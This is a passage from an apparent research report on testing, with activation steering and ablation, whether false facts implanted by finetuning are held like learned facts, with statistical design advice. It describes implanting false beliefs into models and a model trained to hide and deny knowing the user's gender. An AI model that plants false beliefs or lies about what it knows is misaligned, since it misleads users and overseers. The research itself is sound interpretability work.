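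A belief direction can be sufficient to change an answer without being necessary for it. Suppose the score for "350°F" is the sum of 2 points from the belief direction and 3 from a memorised recipe phrase, and the model gives that answer whenever the score is above zero. Ablating the direction leaves 3 points, so the model still answers "350°F". Steering that subtracts 6 points lowers the score to −1, so the answer changes. A direction can also be necessary but not sufficient. If a model must both recall a temperature and treat it as true, ablating the belief direction stops it from giving the answer, but steering along that direction doesn't help with a recipe whose temperature the model can't recall.

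An unchanged answer after ablation is particularly weak evidence that belief didn't matter, because the model may represent truth along more than one direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found five orthogonal directions that each separated true from false well across many subjects, so removing one would leave the other four.

Losing an answer after ablation can also be misleading, because removing almost any direction might do some damage. The usual check is to remove a random direction of the same size. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) ran this check on directions tied to the token that names the correct answer, which are much narrower than a belief direction. Ablating them removed 99 of 116 correct answers, while ablating the random direction removed 3.

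Some directions can be read reliably from a model's activations but have little effect on its answers when used for steering. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) found a stable direction that matched what the evidence in a prompt supported, but intervening on it did not flip the model's yes-or-no answer. Ying and colleagues got a similar result when they steered a small Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. Their most general truth direction, chosen because it classified well everywhere, slightly lowered the log-odds of the correct answer over a wrong one, by 0.07 on average. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised them by 0.05, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only about 1.05. The effect was smallest where the model initially favoured the wrong answer.

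### Moving a premise and watching the conclusion

If a direction represents belief, changing one belief along that direction should affect other beliefs that follow from the changed one. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* with school science questions. One question is whether New York's shortest period of daylight falls in December or June. The prompt gives two premises, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in the winter there, and labels both correct. It then gives either the answer "December", which the premises support, or "June", which they contradict.

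Schouten and colleagues changed how LLaMA-2-13B represented the premises without changing the text. In layers 8 to 14, they shifted the activations at the word "correct" and the full stop after it towards "false", by the distance between the true and false averages. They then used the same direction to measure how strongly the model represented the final answer as true. This measure fell by up to about ten percentage points for answers that the premises supported and rose for answers that they contradicted. The direction found by logistic regression again had a smaller effect than the one found by difference of means.

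This is good evidence that later processing uses the direction, because the researchers changed one sentence and saw the effect in another. But the effect was modest, at ten points, and they measured it with a probe, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have answered differently.

Meaningless text also shifted the reading along the direction. In the 7B model, Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with strings of random letters. For many probes trained on questions without premises, the random letters shifted the reading about as much as the real premises did. For probes trained with premises, they shifted it about half as much.

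### Making a model take back its answer

The retraction study by Yang and Jia found larger effects and measures what the model writes. A model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton", even though it correctly gives her birthplace as Chicago when asked directly. Yang and Jia collected such mistakes from three models, keeping only wrong answers that the same model contradicted when asked about them separately, and added about as many correct answers. They then presented each answer to the model as the start of its own response and let it continue. The models rarely retracted the answer.

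They built the belief direction from 2,400 correct and incorrect answers to unrelated trivia and science questions, none of which involved a retraction. The direction was the difference between the mean activations for correct and incorrect answers at the last token of the answer. They steered only at that token, so the model processed all later tokens normally, with the altered activations in its context.

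| Model | Wrong answers withdrawn, no steering | Steered towards disbelief | Steered towards belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 93% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 84% | 1% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13% | 76% | 0% |

Steering towards disbelief changed how the models treated their answers, regardless of their knowledge of the subject. Without steering, about nine in ten of the answers they withdrew were wrong. With it, only about half were, so they withdrew correct answers nearly as often as wrong ones. A test of belief needs an intervention like this because it should work the same way on implanted facts, which are false, and learned facts, which are usually true.

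In Llama, the belief direction affects more than whether the model keeps writing after its answer. Without steering, Llama stopped right after its answer 74% of the time. Steering towards disbelief cut this to almost nothing, and steering towards belief raised it to 99%. Since a model that stops cannot retract, this alone could have explained why steering changed how often Llama retracted. Yang and Jia therefore added the word "is" after each answer, which forced the model to go on. Llama then retracted 57% of its wrong answers without steering, 97% when steered towards disbelief and 32% when steered towards belief. In Olmo, steering had little effect in this setting until they raised the strength from 1.5 to 5.

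Yang and Jia also traced how the effect reached the later text. A model's attention mechanism determines how much each new token draws on earlier ones (the weights) and what information it takes from them (the values). They copied either the weights or the values from a steered run into an unsteered one. With "is" added, copying the weights from the disbelief run barely changed the share of wrong answers Llama withdrew, but copying the values raised it to 98%, as high as full steering. Steering seems to work mainly by changing what information later tokens take from the answer.

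Retraction might also reflect uncertainty instead of disbelief, since a model's confidence affects its behaviour too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence and cut the share of questions it declined to answer from 66.5% to 7.0%. But Yang and Jia tested three measures of uncertainty, such as how much Llama's answers varied when it was asked repeatedly, and each predicted its retractions little better than chance, while their belief probe did considerably better.

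They also applied the same direction to 188 maths problems that Llama had got wrong, steering at the first mistake and the nine tokens before it. Llama reached the right final answer in 38% of cases when steered towards disbelief and 18% when steered towards belief, which suggests that about half of the improvement from steering towards disbelief came from disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

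### Does the direction encode something narrower?

Like many of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested, a belief direction might partly track which answer the prompt calls for. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) shows how easily this can happen, using a simple game in which the prompt gives a model a secret 0 or 1 to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true answer and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained only on those conversations ranked the truth almost perfectly backwards when the model faced a rival, scoring 0.006 where guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. Jayabahu also changed the letters that stood for 0 and 1 on every trial, so the probe couldn't rely on a particular output letter.

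The game didn't involve steering, but a direction meant for steering needs the same mix of examples. Marks and Tegmark avoided the problem differently, because their sentences about cities weren't answers to questions. The retraction study's results are also hard to explain by answer format, because its direction came from short trivia answers but changed what models wrote in free-form text about their own mistakes.

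Agreement is a harder alternative to rule out. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) steered a Gemma 3 model along an existing truthfulness direction, which made its answers more accurate but hardly affected how often it gave in when a user disagreed. Steering along a separate direction for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, made the model give in much less often and had little effect on accuracy. Truthfulness and deference to the user therefore seem largely separable. That may not hold for a direction built from examples of agreement. The one in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) overlapped almost equally with the activations for agreeing with facts and for agreeing with users' mistakes. Agreement with the surrounding text is also a concern, given how random letters affected the probes of Schouten and colleagues. Adarsh, Maistro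 and Lioma also found in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) that the truth direction for a statement changes when relevant text comes before it, though less in the middle layers than in the early ones.

Likelihood remains a partial explanation of the original result. The direction that Marks and Tegmark built from likely and unlikely text was poor at classifying statements in general, but it still scored 0.70 for making the 13B model call false statements true. This may be because true Spanish translations are much more likely text than false ones (r = 0.95). The direction built from cities and their negations did better, so likelihood probably doesn't explain all of the result.

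Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". This is a natural worry given how such directions may form. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a tiny model on text in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict what came next. A direction learned this way could mark claims typical of reliable texts. SDF documents present the implanted fact as such a claim, so steering along the direction might affect implanted and learned facts alike even if the model held them differently in other respects.

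## How should the responses of implanted and learned facts be compared?

Suppose a researcher steers a model away from an implanted fact and a learned fact by the same amount, and the model stops endorsing only the implanted one. The model may hold the two facts in different ways, or it may have been less sure of the implanted one before steering. To separate these explanations, we need to know how strongly the model favoured each fact at the start and how steering changes its answers.

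### What steering does to the odds

Log-odds are the most convenient scale for comparing the responses. If a model assigns probability p to a claim and 1 − p to its rival, the claim's log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% gives log-odds of 0, 88.1% gives 2, and 99.8% gives 6. A fact's margin is its log-odds before any intervention, and its response slope is how much the log-odds change per unit of steering.

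There is a simple reason to expect steering to add a fixed amount to the log-odds. Suppose the model computes them as a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation h, plus a constant. Adding α times the direction v then gives

w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v)

The last term doesn't contain h, so it is the same for every statement. But real models do a lot of further computation between the steered layer and the answer, so this could easily fail in practice.

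Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested it on personas. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various things, some typical of a psychopath or of someone who thinks life has no meaning, and recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They steered the model towards or away from each persona at 33 strengths, and put up to 128 example answers in character before the question. They then fitted a formula to the results:

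log-odds = am + b + γN^c

Here m is the steering strength, b is the starting log-odds, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and a, γ and c are constants, with c below 1. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. Steering therefore added a roughly constant amount to the log-odds, and the probabilities followed an S-curve, changing most near 50% and hardly at all near 0% or 100%. The examples also added to the log-odds, so a steering test has to keep the prompt fixed or the starting point will move.

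This result supports the log-odds scale, but it doesn't establish that every fact gets the same shift. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test factual beliefs, and their formula fits averages over many prompts better than single responses. The formula broke down at large steering strengths, where the answers drifted towards 50%. One of their models, phi-4-mini, showed no clear response to steering. Ying and colleagues found a weaker effect where a model initially favoured the wrong answer, which also doesn't fit a constant shift. A comparison of implanted and learned facts should therefore measure each fact's slope instead of assuming it.

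Log-odds also have the advantage of comparing a claim with a rival. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved for a simplified model that most single words become more likely as steering increases, then less likely because a few other words take over. They saw the same pattern in real models. Under strong steering, the probability of "True" might therefore fall because some third word had displaced both "True" and "False". If we tracked only that probability, we might mistake the fall for disbelief.

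### Why flip rates mislead

An obvious way to compare facts is to count the answers that flip under steering. The table shows how three hypothetical facts respond at a steering strength of −3.

| Fact | Margin | Slope | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 6 | 1 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Implanted | 2 | 1 | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| Implanted, with a lower slope | 2 | 0.3 | 88.1% | 75.0% |

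Steering lowers the log-odds of each of the first two facts by 3. The learned fact goes from 6 to 3, so the model still endorses it. The implanted fact goes from 2 to −1, so the answer flips. A flip rate would record this as a difference between implanted and learned facts, although only their starting margins differ. The fact in the last row starts with the same margin as the one above it but loses only 0.9. Comparing flip rates for this fact and the learned one would miss a real difference in response, because neither flips.

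The size of the drop in probability is no more reliable. At a strength of −3, the implanted fact with slope 1 falls nearly 14 times as many percentage points as the learned one. At −8, both fall by 87.8 points. At −10, the learned fact falls further (98 points against 88) because it started from a higher probability. Depending on the strength we chose, we could conclude that implanted facts are more, equally or less fragile than learned ones.

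Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found the same problem in real measurements. He compared how strongly steering affected refusals in ordinary chat and when the model worked as an agent with tools. The usual summary is the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat. In all five cases he could score, this ratio was above 1 at some steering strengths and below 1 at others. For one Qwen model it ranged from 10 down to 0.8. Pinto recommends measuring the whole curve and comparing the strengths at which each setting reaches half its full effect.

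We need to report a fact's margin and slope separately, because two facts that differ in both can reach even odds at the same steering strength. A fact reaches even odds when steering cancels its margin, which takes a strength whose size is the margin divided by the slope. A fact with margin 6 and slope 1 reaches even odds at −6, and so does a fact with margin 2 and slope one third.

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they measure people's beliefs. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* studies how repeating a statement makes it seem truer, and notes that two influences may interact on one scale but add up on another. For example, repetition might have a larger effect on moderately plausible statements than on obvious ones when measured in percentages, but the same effect on both when measured in log-odds.

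Slopes in log-odds are best compared between implanted and learned facts with similar margins, because steering adds a constant amount only approximately and over a limited range. A fact that starts at 6 passes through a different part of that range from one that starts at 2, so their slopes can differ even if implanted and learned facts respond to steering in the same way.

### Steering and ablation measure different things

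Even two facts with the same margin and the same response to steering may depend on the belief direction to different degrees. A toy model, meant only as an illustration, makes this easier to see:

log-odds = k·p + r

Here p is the statement's component along the belief direction, k is how strongly the answer responds to that component, and r is support that bypasses the direction, such as a memorised phrase. Steering changes p by the chosen amount. Ablation sets p to 0 and leaves r unchanged.

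| Fact | k | p | r | Margin | After steering by −3 | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Facts A and B respond identically to steering. Under ablation, A falls to even odds while B keeps a probability of 82%, because most of B's support does not go through the belief direction. An implanted fact might well look like B if training mainly drilled the model on a stock sentence. A and C respond identically to ablation, but steering flips A and leaves C at 62%. Steering measures k, the answer's sensitivity to the direction, and ablation measures k·p, the amount of existing support that goes through it. An experiment that ran only one of these tests could find implanted and learned facts equivalent when they differ greatly on the other.

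Ablation has a further complication, because it moves different facts by different amounts. Setting p to 0 moves A by 2 units and B by only half a unit. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat this as a general problem. They take a statement and its opposite, such as a true sentence and a false one that differ in a single detail, and measure every intervention on a scale set by that pair. On their scale, +1 leaves the statement's component as it was, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements, and −1 gives it the opposite statement's value. If v is the value that an intervention imposes, m is the halfway point, and Δ is the opposite statement's value minus the statement's own, then the dose is

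λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

In the earlier example, where true statements had a component of 6 along the belief direction and false ones 4, ablating a true statement is a dose of 2 × 5 / −2 = −5. For a fact whose two versions lie closer together, at 5.2 and 4.8, the same ablation is a dose of −25. If a model separated implanted claims from their rivals less sharply than learned ones, ablation would therefore be a much stronger dose for the implanted claims. Resetting each statement to the halfway point of its own pair avoids this. Resetting every statement to one overall average gives a dose close to 0 across a balanced set, but the dose can be far from 0 for individual pairs.

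### A fair design

A fair experiment would compare facts that differ as little as possible except in how the model acquired them. Implanted facts are better matched with obscure learned facts than with well-known ones, whose margins are probably much larger. Researchers could also train on the documents for longer or shorter times to bring the implanted facts' margins into the same range. They should match facts using one set of question wordings and measure the response with another. Otherwise, some facts will seem to match only because a margin happened to measure high or low, and the difference will reappear when the experiment begins.

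Matching on topic means comparing the implanted claim that cakes bake at 450°F with a true one, such as that meringues bake at about 200°F. The documents about cakes might also have changed the model's margin on the meringue claim, so it helps to check that this margin is the same before and after finetuning. Plausibility is harder to match. Slocum and colleagues measured an implanted claim's plausibility by the original model's log-probability for it, but for a learned fact this partly reflects that the model has already learned it. Surprising truths, such as that a day on Venus is longer than its year, are probably the closest match for egregious falsehoods. People who don't know which claims are true could rate how plausible each one sounds.

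The question format should also be the same for all facts, with "Yes" endorsing the fact in half of the questions and "No" endorsing it in the other half. Bigelow and colleagues balanced their persona questions this way. Without that balance, a direction that only made the model more likely to answer "No" would appear to lower belief.

Implanted true facts are an important control, as they were for the adversarial probe, especially if the model didn't already know them. Researchers can use events after the model's training cutoff, implanting the real outcome of one event and an invented outcome of another. If both kinds of implanted fact had lower slopes than learned facts, the cause would more likely be the implanting than the falsehood.

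Researchers should fit the belief direction on statements unrelated to any of the test facts, and fit it separately in the original and finetuned models, since finetuning can damage or rotate it. They should also steer the learned facts in both models. If the learned facts also respond less after finetuning, a low slope for the implanted fact is partly a general effect of the training.

Directions fitted in different models may differ in length, which can distort the comparison. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), several refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B ranged in length from about 2.4 to 5.4. When scaled to length 1, they flipped a typical prompt at similar strengths. Without scaling, the multiple of each direction needed to flip the prompt ranged from 0.87 to 2.49, mostly because the lengths differed. Scaling the directions to the same length before steering removes this problem.

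Researchers should also steer with random vectors of the same length and with vectors orthogonal to the belief direction. If these lower the log-odds of implanted facts as much as the belief direction does, the facts are fragile in general, and the belief direction's effect is little evidence about belief. Random vectors may be too weak a control, since changing activations in a meaningless direction often has little effect on a model. A stricter control would use orthogonal directions along which activations normally vary a lot, such as one for the topic or formality of the text.

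Each fact then needs a full curve of responses in both directions. Pinto fitted a curve only if it had at least five strengths that spanned a fourfold range and included points on both sides of the halfway response. He also set an upper limit on the strength, because steering too strongly can distort the fit. When one OLMo model was steered to refuse in the agent setting, steering had almost its full effect at a strength of 30 and almost none at 43, where the output had become incoherent. Because of this collapse, the fitted curve put the halfway point at 37, which made the agent setting seem much harder to steer than chat. The measured responses crossed halfway at strengths that suggested it was slightly easier.

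Very strong steering could also make implanted and learned facts look falsely alike. Models rescale their activations to a standard size, so a large enough added vector outweighs everything else in them. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the output then stops depending on the prompt. Every fact would end up with the same log-odds, whether it was implanted or learned.

The log-odds of the first answer word are the cleanest measure, but scoring longer answers is also useful because a model may change its answer partway through. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards irrelevant subjects while asking them to explain something. Llama 3.3 70B, the model in which Slocum and colleagues implanted most of their facts, sometimes interrupted itself with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and started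 again. It did so and improved in 3.8% of its answers, even though the steering was still on. The smaller models did this less than 1% of the time, and no model restarted like this without steering. If a steered model first rejected an implanted fact and then returned to it, the first word and the full answer would give opposite results, so researchers should report both.

No published experiment appears to have applied all these controls to implanted facts.

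### How close is close enough?

If an experiment like this finds no significant difference between the slopes of implanted and learned facts, it would be wrong to conclude that the slopes are the same. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists, describes drawing that conclusion as a common error, and *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* explains that a study can miss a real difference because it has too few subjects or its data vary too much. A small enough study of implanted facts would almost always find no significant difference, even if the slopes differed.

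Equivalence testing assumes that the responses differ by more than a trivial amount until the data show otherwise. Before the experiment, researchers choose the largest difference they would regard as too small to matter. Statisticians call this the equivalence margin, but this report calls it the "tolerance" to avoid confusion with a fact's own margin. Researchers then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the tolerance and the other to rule out a difference below minus the tolerance. They may claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus the tolerance and plus the tolerance.

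Suppose learned facts have an average slope of 1 and the tolerance is 0.2. If the difference in slope is −0.05 with an interval from −0.12 to 0.02, the two kinds of fact are equivalent by this standard. If the difference is the same but the interval runs from −0.35 to 0.25, the experiment is inconclusive. A conventional test would find no significant difference in either case. An interval from −0.17 to −0.07 would show a real difference that is too small to matter.

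The tolerance needs some justification, since a generous one makes almost anything equivalent. One reasonable choice is to measure how much average slopes differ between groups of learned facts, such as geography and chemistry, and ask whether implanted facts differ from learned ones by more than that. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, gives the tightest tolerance its data would support instead of fixing one. This would be useful for a first experiment on implanted facts, when nobody knows how much slopes normally vary. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) used a different safeguard, committing before the experiment not to treat a failure to find a difference as equivalence.

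The measurements should be in log-odds here as well. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* showed in simulations that equivalence tests tend to find equivalence when most scores are at the top or bottom of the scale, even if the groups differ. For example, if two facts each have a margin of 6 but their slopes are 1 and 0.3, steering at strength −1 gives them probabilities of 99.3% and 99.7%. These probabilities are almost identical, even though the first fact responds more than three times as strongly as the second.

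Showing equivalence also takes more data than researchers might expect. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, revisited a comparison of two ways of training an image model. The average scores differed by less than 0.006, within the tolerance of 0.01, but the comparison had only two training runs per method and failed to show equivalence. They calculated that it had about a 3% chance of succeeding, and that an 80% chance would have taken about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

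They count training runs rather than test items because retraining can change the result in ways that extra test items won't show. Similarly, asking one finetuned model 40 questions about cakes provides far fewer than 40 independent observations of implanted facts. The questions measure one fact in one run precisely, but they don't show how much slopes vary between facts or between repeated trainings. If slopes varied between facts with a standard deviation of 0.3, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a tolerance of 0.2 would require about 40 implanted and 40 learned facts, assuming there was no true difference. The main study by Slocum and colleagues had only 24 facts, though careful matching could reduce the number needed.

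### When later layers undo the change

Even with enough data, an intervention may seem to have no effect because the rest of the model compensates for it. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described an early case in factual recall, where after one attention layer was ablated, another made up for part of the loss.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much later parts of a model compensate when an earlier part is removed. They compared how much the part contributes directly to the score of the correct next word with how much that score falls when the part is removed. If a part contributes 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3. They removed attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, from several families of models. Repair was common but usually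 incomplete, and it varied a great deal from one word to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair comes from rescaling activations. Removing a component usually makes the activation shorter, so rescaling enlarges everything that remains. In the toy model, ablating p could increase r, making a fact like B look even less dependent on the belief direction. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling could make up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average in many layers, a figure they consider rough.

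Another source is neurons that partly cancel what earlier parts of the model have written. Suppose an early part raises a score by 1 and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 0.7. Removing the early part then lowers the score by only 0.3, because the later neuron no longer has anything to cancel. Similarly, the answer for the implanted fact with a slope of 0.3 might barely use the belief direction, or it might use the direction as strongly as a learned fact does while a later neuron cancels most of the effect.

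Ahmad and colleagues found that such cancelling is already under way before anyone intervenes. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and in each model identified one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They then gradually changed those neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later units. The contributions of 68 units changed roughly linearly with the size of the intervention, and 52 of those 68 worked against the main neurons. If later units had switched on only when the signal disappeared, their contributions would have stayed flat and then risen suddenly. This is encouraging for steering experiments because this cancelling lowers the slope without bending the curve much, at least for moderate interventions. The result doesn't show whether models cancel implanted and learned facts to the same extent.

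The layer at which a model is steered also matters. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models long strings of letters produced by a random process with hidden states. A "belief state" here is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those hidden states. When they changed this belief state in roughly the first third of the layers, later layers seemed to erase the change and restore the original. Changes made in later layers lasted and altered the models' predictions. A belief about oven temperatures is quite different, but steering it in early layers might fail in the same way.

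Self-repair makes a null result ambiguous. As Rushing and Nanda point out, when removing part of a model has no effect, that part may be irrelevant, or it may be important but the rest of the model fully compensates for its loss. If ablating the belief direction removed the model's support for a learned fact but not for an implanted one, the implanted fact might not depend on that direction, or the model might be better at repairing it.

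Researchers can narrow this down by measuring the belief direction again in later layers to see whether the component they removed has come back. If it has, they can repeat the ablation at every layer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses another method, which is to remove the main components first and then look for others that become important only in their absence. For an implanted fact, this would mean ablating the belief direction and then removing the parts of the model that had started to contribute more. If the model then stopped giving the implanted answer, even though removing those parts alone had done little, the direction probably did support the fact and the model had been compensating for its loss.

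## What have steering and ablation shown on implanted facts so far?

No published experiment appears to have steered or ablated a single belief direction and compared the effects on implanted facts and matched learned facts. The nearest experiments each lack part of that design. Yang and Jia steered finetuned models along a belief direction, but the finetuning taught the models to judge their own answers and implanted no facts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used models with false facts implanted by SDF, but they steered and ablated an implant-specific direction, the average difference in activations between the finetuned model and the original. Other researchers have intervened on claims supplied in a prompt, on a secret, on beliefs about the self and on edited facts.

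### A belief direction from before finetuning

Sturgeon and colleagues found that finetuning can rotate a belief direction, so a direction identified before finetuning could be useless for testing an SDF model. But in the retraction study, Yang and Jia could still control their finetuned models with directions they had identified before finetuning.

Yang and Jia finetuned the three models from that study on answers to questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". They added "is the correct answer" after each correct answer and "is not the correct answer" after each wrong one. Qwen2.5 7B withdrew 11% of its wrong answers before this training and 79% after it. They then steered the finetuned models, using the directions and strengths they had chosen for the original ones.

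| Finetuned model | Answers | Withdrawn, no steering | Steered towards belief | Steered towards disbelief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong | 85% | 28% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct | 24% | 3% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wrong | 79% | 20% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Correct | 16% | 1% | 99% |
| Olmo 2 7B | Wrong | 85% | 24% | 99% |
| Olmo 2 7B | Correct | 11% | 0.2% | 92% |

The rates for correct answers follow from Yang and Jia's reported precision (the share of withdrawn answers that were wrong) because the test sets had equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. The steered models kept the format they had learned in training, and steering changed only which of the two sentences they wrote.

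These figures allow a rough version of the comparison we would like to make for implanted facts, since they cover false and true claims in the same model under the same steering. Only steering towards belief is useful here, because steering towards disbelief made the models withdraw nearly every answer. In Qwen and Llama, steering towards belief reduced withdrawals of wrong and correct answers by about the same amount in log-odds (2.7 and 2.6 in Qwen, 2.6 and 2.4 in Llama). In percentage points, Qwen's withdrawals fell by 59 for wrong answers and only 14 for correct ones, because the two rates started at different levels. Olmo's falls in log-odds were 2.9 and 4.3, but the second figure depends on a single correct answer that the steered model still withdrew.

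This is cruder than measuring a response slope for each answer, because a group has a single withdrawal rate even if its answers have very different margins. The wrong answers were also slips rather than implanted beliefs, and the original model contradicted them when asked about them separately.

Yang and Jia also applied their original belief probes to the finetuned models. The probes still predicted which answers a model would withdraw, and they separated correct answers from wrong ones better than before. Finetuning therefore seems to have moved answers along an existing direction without changing what that direction does. If SDF likewise moves "cakes bake at 450°F" towards the "true" end of the existing direction, steering should affect the claim much as it affects a learned fact. But SDF's task is harder, because it has to make a model accept a figure that contradicts its existing knowledge.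 Yang and Jia's finetuning only had to make models use what they had already learned about where the politicians were born.

A weak response to steering can reflect the choice of layers rather than how much belief matters. On Yang and Jia's second set of questions, which asked for the child of a named parent, steering layers 6 to 14 towards belief cut Llama's withdrawals of wrong answers from 90% to 58%, while steering layers 6 to 20 cut them to 23%. An implanted fact could likewise look resistant to steering if the researchers had chosen their layers using learned facts.

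### Claims supplied in the prompt

Adarsh and colleagues come closest to testing how steering affects a fact stated in a prompt. They gave four models statements to judge, with and without a relevant passage. In one set of statements, the passage contradicted what models tend to have learned. For each set, they computed the average difference between activations for true and false answers, scaled it to length 1, and added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations on held-out statements. They counted how often the model's answer switched from true to false or from false to true.

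In three of the models, steering flipped at least 98% of answers in every case but one, with or without a passage, so we can learn little from comparing the two conditions. Only Qwen3-4B's flip rate was low enough for a difference to show.

| Statements | Answers flipped, no passage | Answers flipped, with passage |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed borders | 58% | 50% |
| Political claims | 59% | 43% |
| Scientific claims | 93% | 90% |
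| Film plots | 92% | 83% |
| Lobbying, with the text of a bill | 45% | 33% |
| Lobbying, with a description of the company | 98% | 48% |
| Facts with an agreeing passage | 100% | 100% |
| Facts with a conflicting passage | 57% | 11% |

The last row might mean that a claim the model has just read in a convincing passage is harder to move along the truth direction than a claim from its own memory. However, the company descriptions, which were not written to contradict what the model knew, reduced flips by even more percentage points. The two sets of facts also differed before the model saw any passage, at 100% and 57%, so something about the statements themselves must have mattered too.

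The choice of steering strength also makes the comparison harder. For each model, set of statements and condition, Adarsh and colleagues picked the layer and strength that flipped the most answers. For Qwen, the best strength was 50 in 14 of the 16 cases, and no model's best strength was higher. If 50 was the most they tried, stronger steering might have flipped many more of the answers that followed a conflicting passage. A full curve of flip rate against steering strength is needed to settle this.

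They also don't say whether they used one direction for both conditions or fitted a new one for prompts that included a passage. This matters because they found that conflicting passages rotate the truth direction further than agreeing ones. A direction fitted without passages would then match the activations it was meant to change less well, and the model would respond less even if it held the claim no more firmly.

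A further problem with treating these flips as changes of belief is that each prompt told the model which answer to give. Adarsh and colleagues kept only the statements on which the model complied, so a flipped answer means that steering overrode an instruction. Steering may fail to do that for reasons unrelated to the truth of the statement.

In a smaller test, Yang and Jia put the false sentence "Barack Obama is a politician who was born in New York City" before unrelated questions. Llama withdrew 47% of its wrong answers without steering, 83% when steered towards disbelief and 2% when steered towards belief. They applied the steering to the model's own answer, not to the sentence about Obama, so this shows only that a false sentence in the prompt doesn't stop steering from working.

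### A secret trained into a model

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) steered a version of Llama 3.3 70B that knows the user's gender from finetuning but denies knowing it. Their main aim was to detect such lies, and the steering was a small side experiment.

Their "knowledge direction" separates questions the model can answer from questions nobody can answer. To compute it, they used 60 questions with well-known answers and 60 about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same scripted denial, such as "I do not know the answer", as the model's reply to every question, then subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the known ones. Because the replies were identical, the direction could not come from differences in their wording, though the questions still differed in topic and form.

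Al Zami and colleagues built this direction inside the finetuned model, where it distinguished lies about gender from honest denials fairly well. It scored 0.861, against 0.5 for guessing, but its margin over random directions was thin, since the best few per cent of them scored above 0.824. When the same conversations were run through the original Llama, the score was only 0.629, which suggests that the signal came from the finetuning. On a Mistral model with the same kind of secret, the direction scored 0.440.

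They then steered the finetuned Llama along the direction. The model revealed the gender more often than it did with a random direction of the same size, but its belief about the gender did not change. Both adding and subtracting the direction increased disclosure, which is odd if the direction represents knowledge, since the two should then have opposite effects. Every disclosure came in a conversation where an earlier turn suggested a man was speaking. Perhaps the steering only weakened the trained habit of denial and let the model say what the conversation had already suggested.

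The experiment had 20 items per condition and one random direction for comparison. Claude, an AI model, labelled the answers and was not blinded to which condition each came from. Al Zami and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

Learned knowledge showed a similar pattern. On questions about hazardous subjects, subtracting the knowledge direction from the ordinary Llama model raised the share of answers it denied knowing from 5% to 70%. At double the strength, it denied knowing 17 of 20. Random directions raised denials by at most 10 percentage points at the lower strength. Yet the model still gave the same answers when asked for them in a separate question. Adding the direction had no usable effect, and steering had no effect on general-knowledge questions.

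In both cases, steering changed what the model disclosed but not its underlying answer. We can't compare the sizes of the effects, because the prompts, directions and measures differed. The unchanged belief also doesn't show that trained-in claims resist steering, because a direction for whether the model has an answer need not affect what that answer is.

### Steering along the change that finetuning made

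A belief direction comes from statements unrelated to the implanted fact. Minder and colleagues took the opposite approach and looked for whatever the finetuning had added. They ran an original model and its finetuned version on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

δ = average of (h_finetuned − h_original)

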